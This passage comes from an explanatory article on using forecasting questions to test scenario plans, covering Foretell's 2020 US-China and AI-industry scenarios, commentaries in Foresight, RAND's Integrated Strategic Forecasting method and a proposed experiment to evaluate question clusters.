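Page and colleagues tried a simplified version of question clusters in 2020 on Foretell, a forecasting site with about 1,000 registered users, mainly graduate students. They crossed tensions between the United States and China with the fortunes of the American AI industry. This gave four possible scenarios for 2025, but they left out falling tensions with a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely. The other three were:

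- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the industry declines.

Page and colleagues broke each scenario down into developments that should come before it and found measures for each development. For rising tensions, these included trade, visas and public opinion. A computer extended each measure's past trend, and users made their own forecasts. The researchers then divided the gap between the users' forecast and the trend by the width of the trend's 95 per cent confidence range. Users expected trade with China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the trend, and the range was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9. Averaging this with scores of 1.1, 0.5 and 0 for three other measures gave rising tensions a score of 0.6.

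They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. However, their figures also support a different conclusion. In this table, a plus sign means that the users' forecasts supported the scenario:

| Development | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Defence spending on AI research | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
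| Commercial spending on AI research | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers | +0.3 | −0.3 | – |
| Remote work in technology | −5.2 | +5.2 | – |
| **Sum** | **−4.3** | **+4.3** | **+1.0** |

Simply adding up the measures gives the highest total to the scenario that Page and colleagues considered least likely. This is because of one measure, the number of remote jobs for software engineers, which had soared during the pandemic. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate totals, because with so few measures a total would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. That was wise, but it left readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and they could have reached almost any conclusion.

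By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in the "Tense Economic-Security Balance" scenario. One success out of three scenarios is weak evidence, and at least one of the forecasts behind it was wrong. Users expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, while the past trend pointed to $647 billion. The actual figure was about $657 billion, although relations between the two governments were still poor. Trade was therefore a bad measure of tensions, and the users' forecast of it was less accurate than the trend.

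### The replies in *Foresight*

Foresight (2021), a journal for forecasters, republished Scoblic and Tetlock's article with six commentaries. The commentators were forecasting academics and practitioners, and several were sceptical of putting probabilities on scenarios, although most of the resistance comes from scenario planners. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, report that the main objection was that people can quantify risk but perhaps not deep uncertainty. Batchelor (2021), in *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*, discusses obstacles to assigning probabilities to uncertain events at all.

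This objection applies more to the scenarios than to the questions. Whether a European firm will sign up dealers in five states by next December is an ordinary forecasting question, even if nobody can put a sound probability on the state of the market in ten years. A company could follow the questions and treat them as evidence for or against each scenario without calculating an overall probability. It could not then compare average payoffs, but it would still learn whether events were departing from its plan.

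Fildes, who wrote one of the six commentaries, later summed up another doubt, that the skill of the best forecasters is real but too slight to make much difference to scenarios. He thought it more promising to check whether a scenario still fits the facts as they develop, which is close to what question clusters do.

He also argues that scenario planners have neglected forecasting, even though any scenario worth having must include forecasts. The sweeper company's trends, for example, are forecasts that everyone accepts. Goodwin (2019), in *Scenarios and Forecasts*, had also suggested combining the two. But people who are good at one may not be good at the other. Fildes cites a 2019 study of the Syrian refugee crisis by Wicke and colleagues, in which people wrote scenarios and made forecasts from them. Those who wrote better scenarios did not make more accurate forecasts. A company might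 therefore do well to have different people write the scenarios and make the forecasts.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. As part of this programme, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus developed a fuller method, which they call Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps:

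1. **Scope the issue.** The team agrees on the topic, the aims, the timeline and who has a stake in the result.
2. **Break it down.** The team writes scenarios in the usual way, divides them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions.
3. **Draw a forecasting map.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers, and decides which matter most.
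4. **Feed the forecasts back.** The team uses the forecasters' probabilities and reasons to revise the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, it reconsiders the assumptions behind the map.
5. **Report and repeat.** The team briefs policymakers at a time that suits their planning cycle, then starts again.

*RAND Forecasting Initiative's Issue Decomposition* defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, a sub-driver as one part of a driver, and a signal as a specific event or measurement that shows which way a driver is heading. For the sweeper company, technological change could be a driver, the price of batteries a sub-driver, and the first order for electric sweepers from a large city a signal.

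The developers' example asks how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) as desktop products. They used AI in Radiant, a Metaculus tool for mapping how forecasts relate to one another, to draw the map. A hypothetical branch of such a map might start with employers' trust in agents as a driver and security as a sub-driver. The signal could be large companies banning agents from their computers, and the question could be whether at least 50 of the Fortune 500 will have announced such a ban by a given date. AI can suggest hundreds of questions like this within minutes, so the harder task is choosing which ones are worth forecasting.

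For this, the developers calculate the value of information, as in the earlier estimate of the most that research was worth to the sweeper company. Suppose the company now gives "gradual adjustment" a 60 per cent chance and the other two scenarios 20 per cent each. Its best option is the full expansion, with an average payoff of $9.4 million. If it could first find out whether repair orders will rise while new orders fall, it would source overseas if they will and expand if they won't. Given the earlier estimates of how often that signal appears, its average payoff would rise to $10.7 million, so finding out is worth up to $1.3 million.

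To calculate this, the team needs at least rough probabilities for the scenarios before it collects any forecasts. A team that rejects such probabilities can still ask which answers would change its decision, but it can't calculate how much each answer is worth.

### What testing the method has had

The developers describe Integrated Strategic Forecasting as exploratory. The AI agents example shows how to draw a map but doesn't test whether the map improves judgement. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, but its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, more than 200,000 forecasts and 298 scored questions, so readers can see who was accurate on individual questions. However, accurate answers wouldn't show that the team had asked the right questions or drawn the right conclusions about a scenario.

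Other recent work doesn't fill this gap. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) explains how intelligence analysts could add forecasting to scenario planning and their other established methods, but it doesn't report a trial. Metaculus has described a framework in which forecasters estimate how much one event would change the chance of another. This would let a team use forecasts instead of guesses to link questions to scenarios, but Metaculus had tried the framework only a few times before publishing it.

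Researchers could test clusters without waiting ten years by writing two-by-two scenarios for 40 subjects that will be settled within three years, such as elections, commodity prices and new regulations. They would define the four cells so that exactly one must occur. Some teams, chosen at random, would get only the scenarios, while the others would also get a cluster of questions with regular forecasts. Every team would give probabilities for the four cells each quarter. A third group, made up of experienced forecasters, would estimate the same probabilities without a cluster. If this group scored as well as the teams with clusters, a company could skip building clusters and ask experienced forecasters to estimate the scenarios directly.
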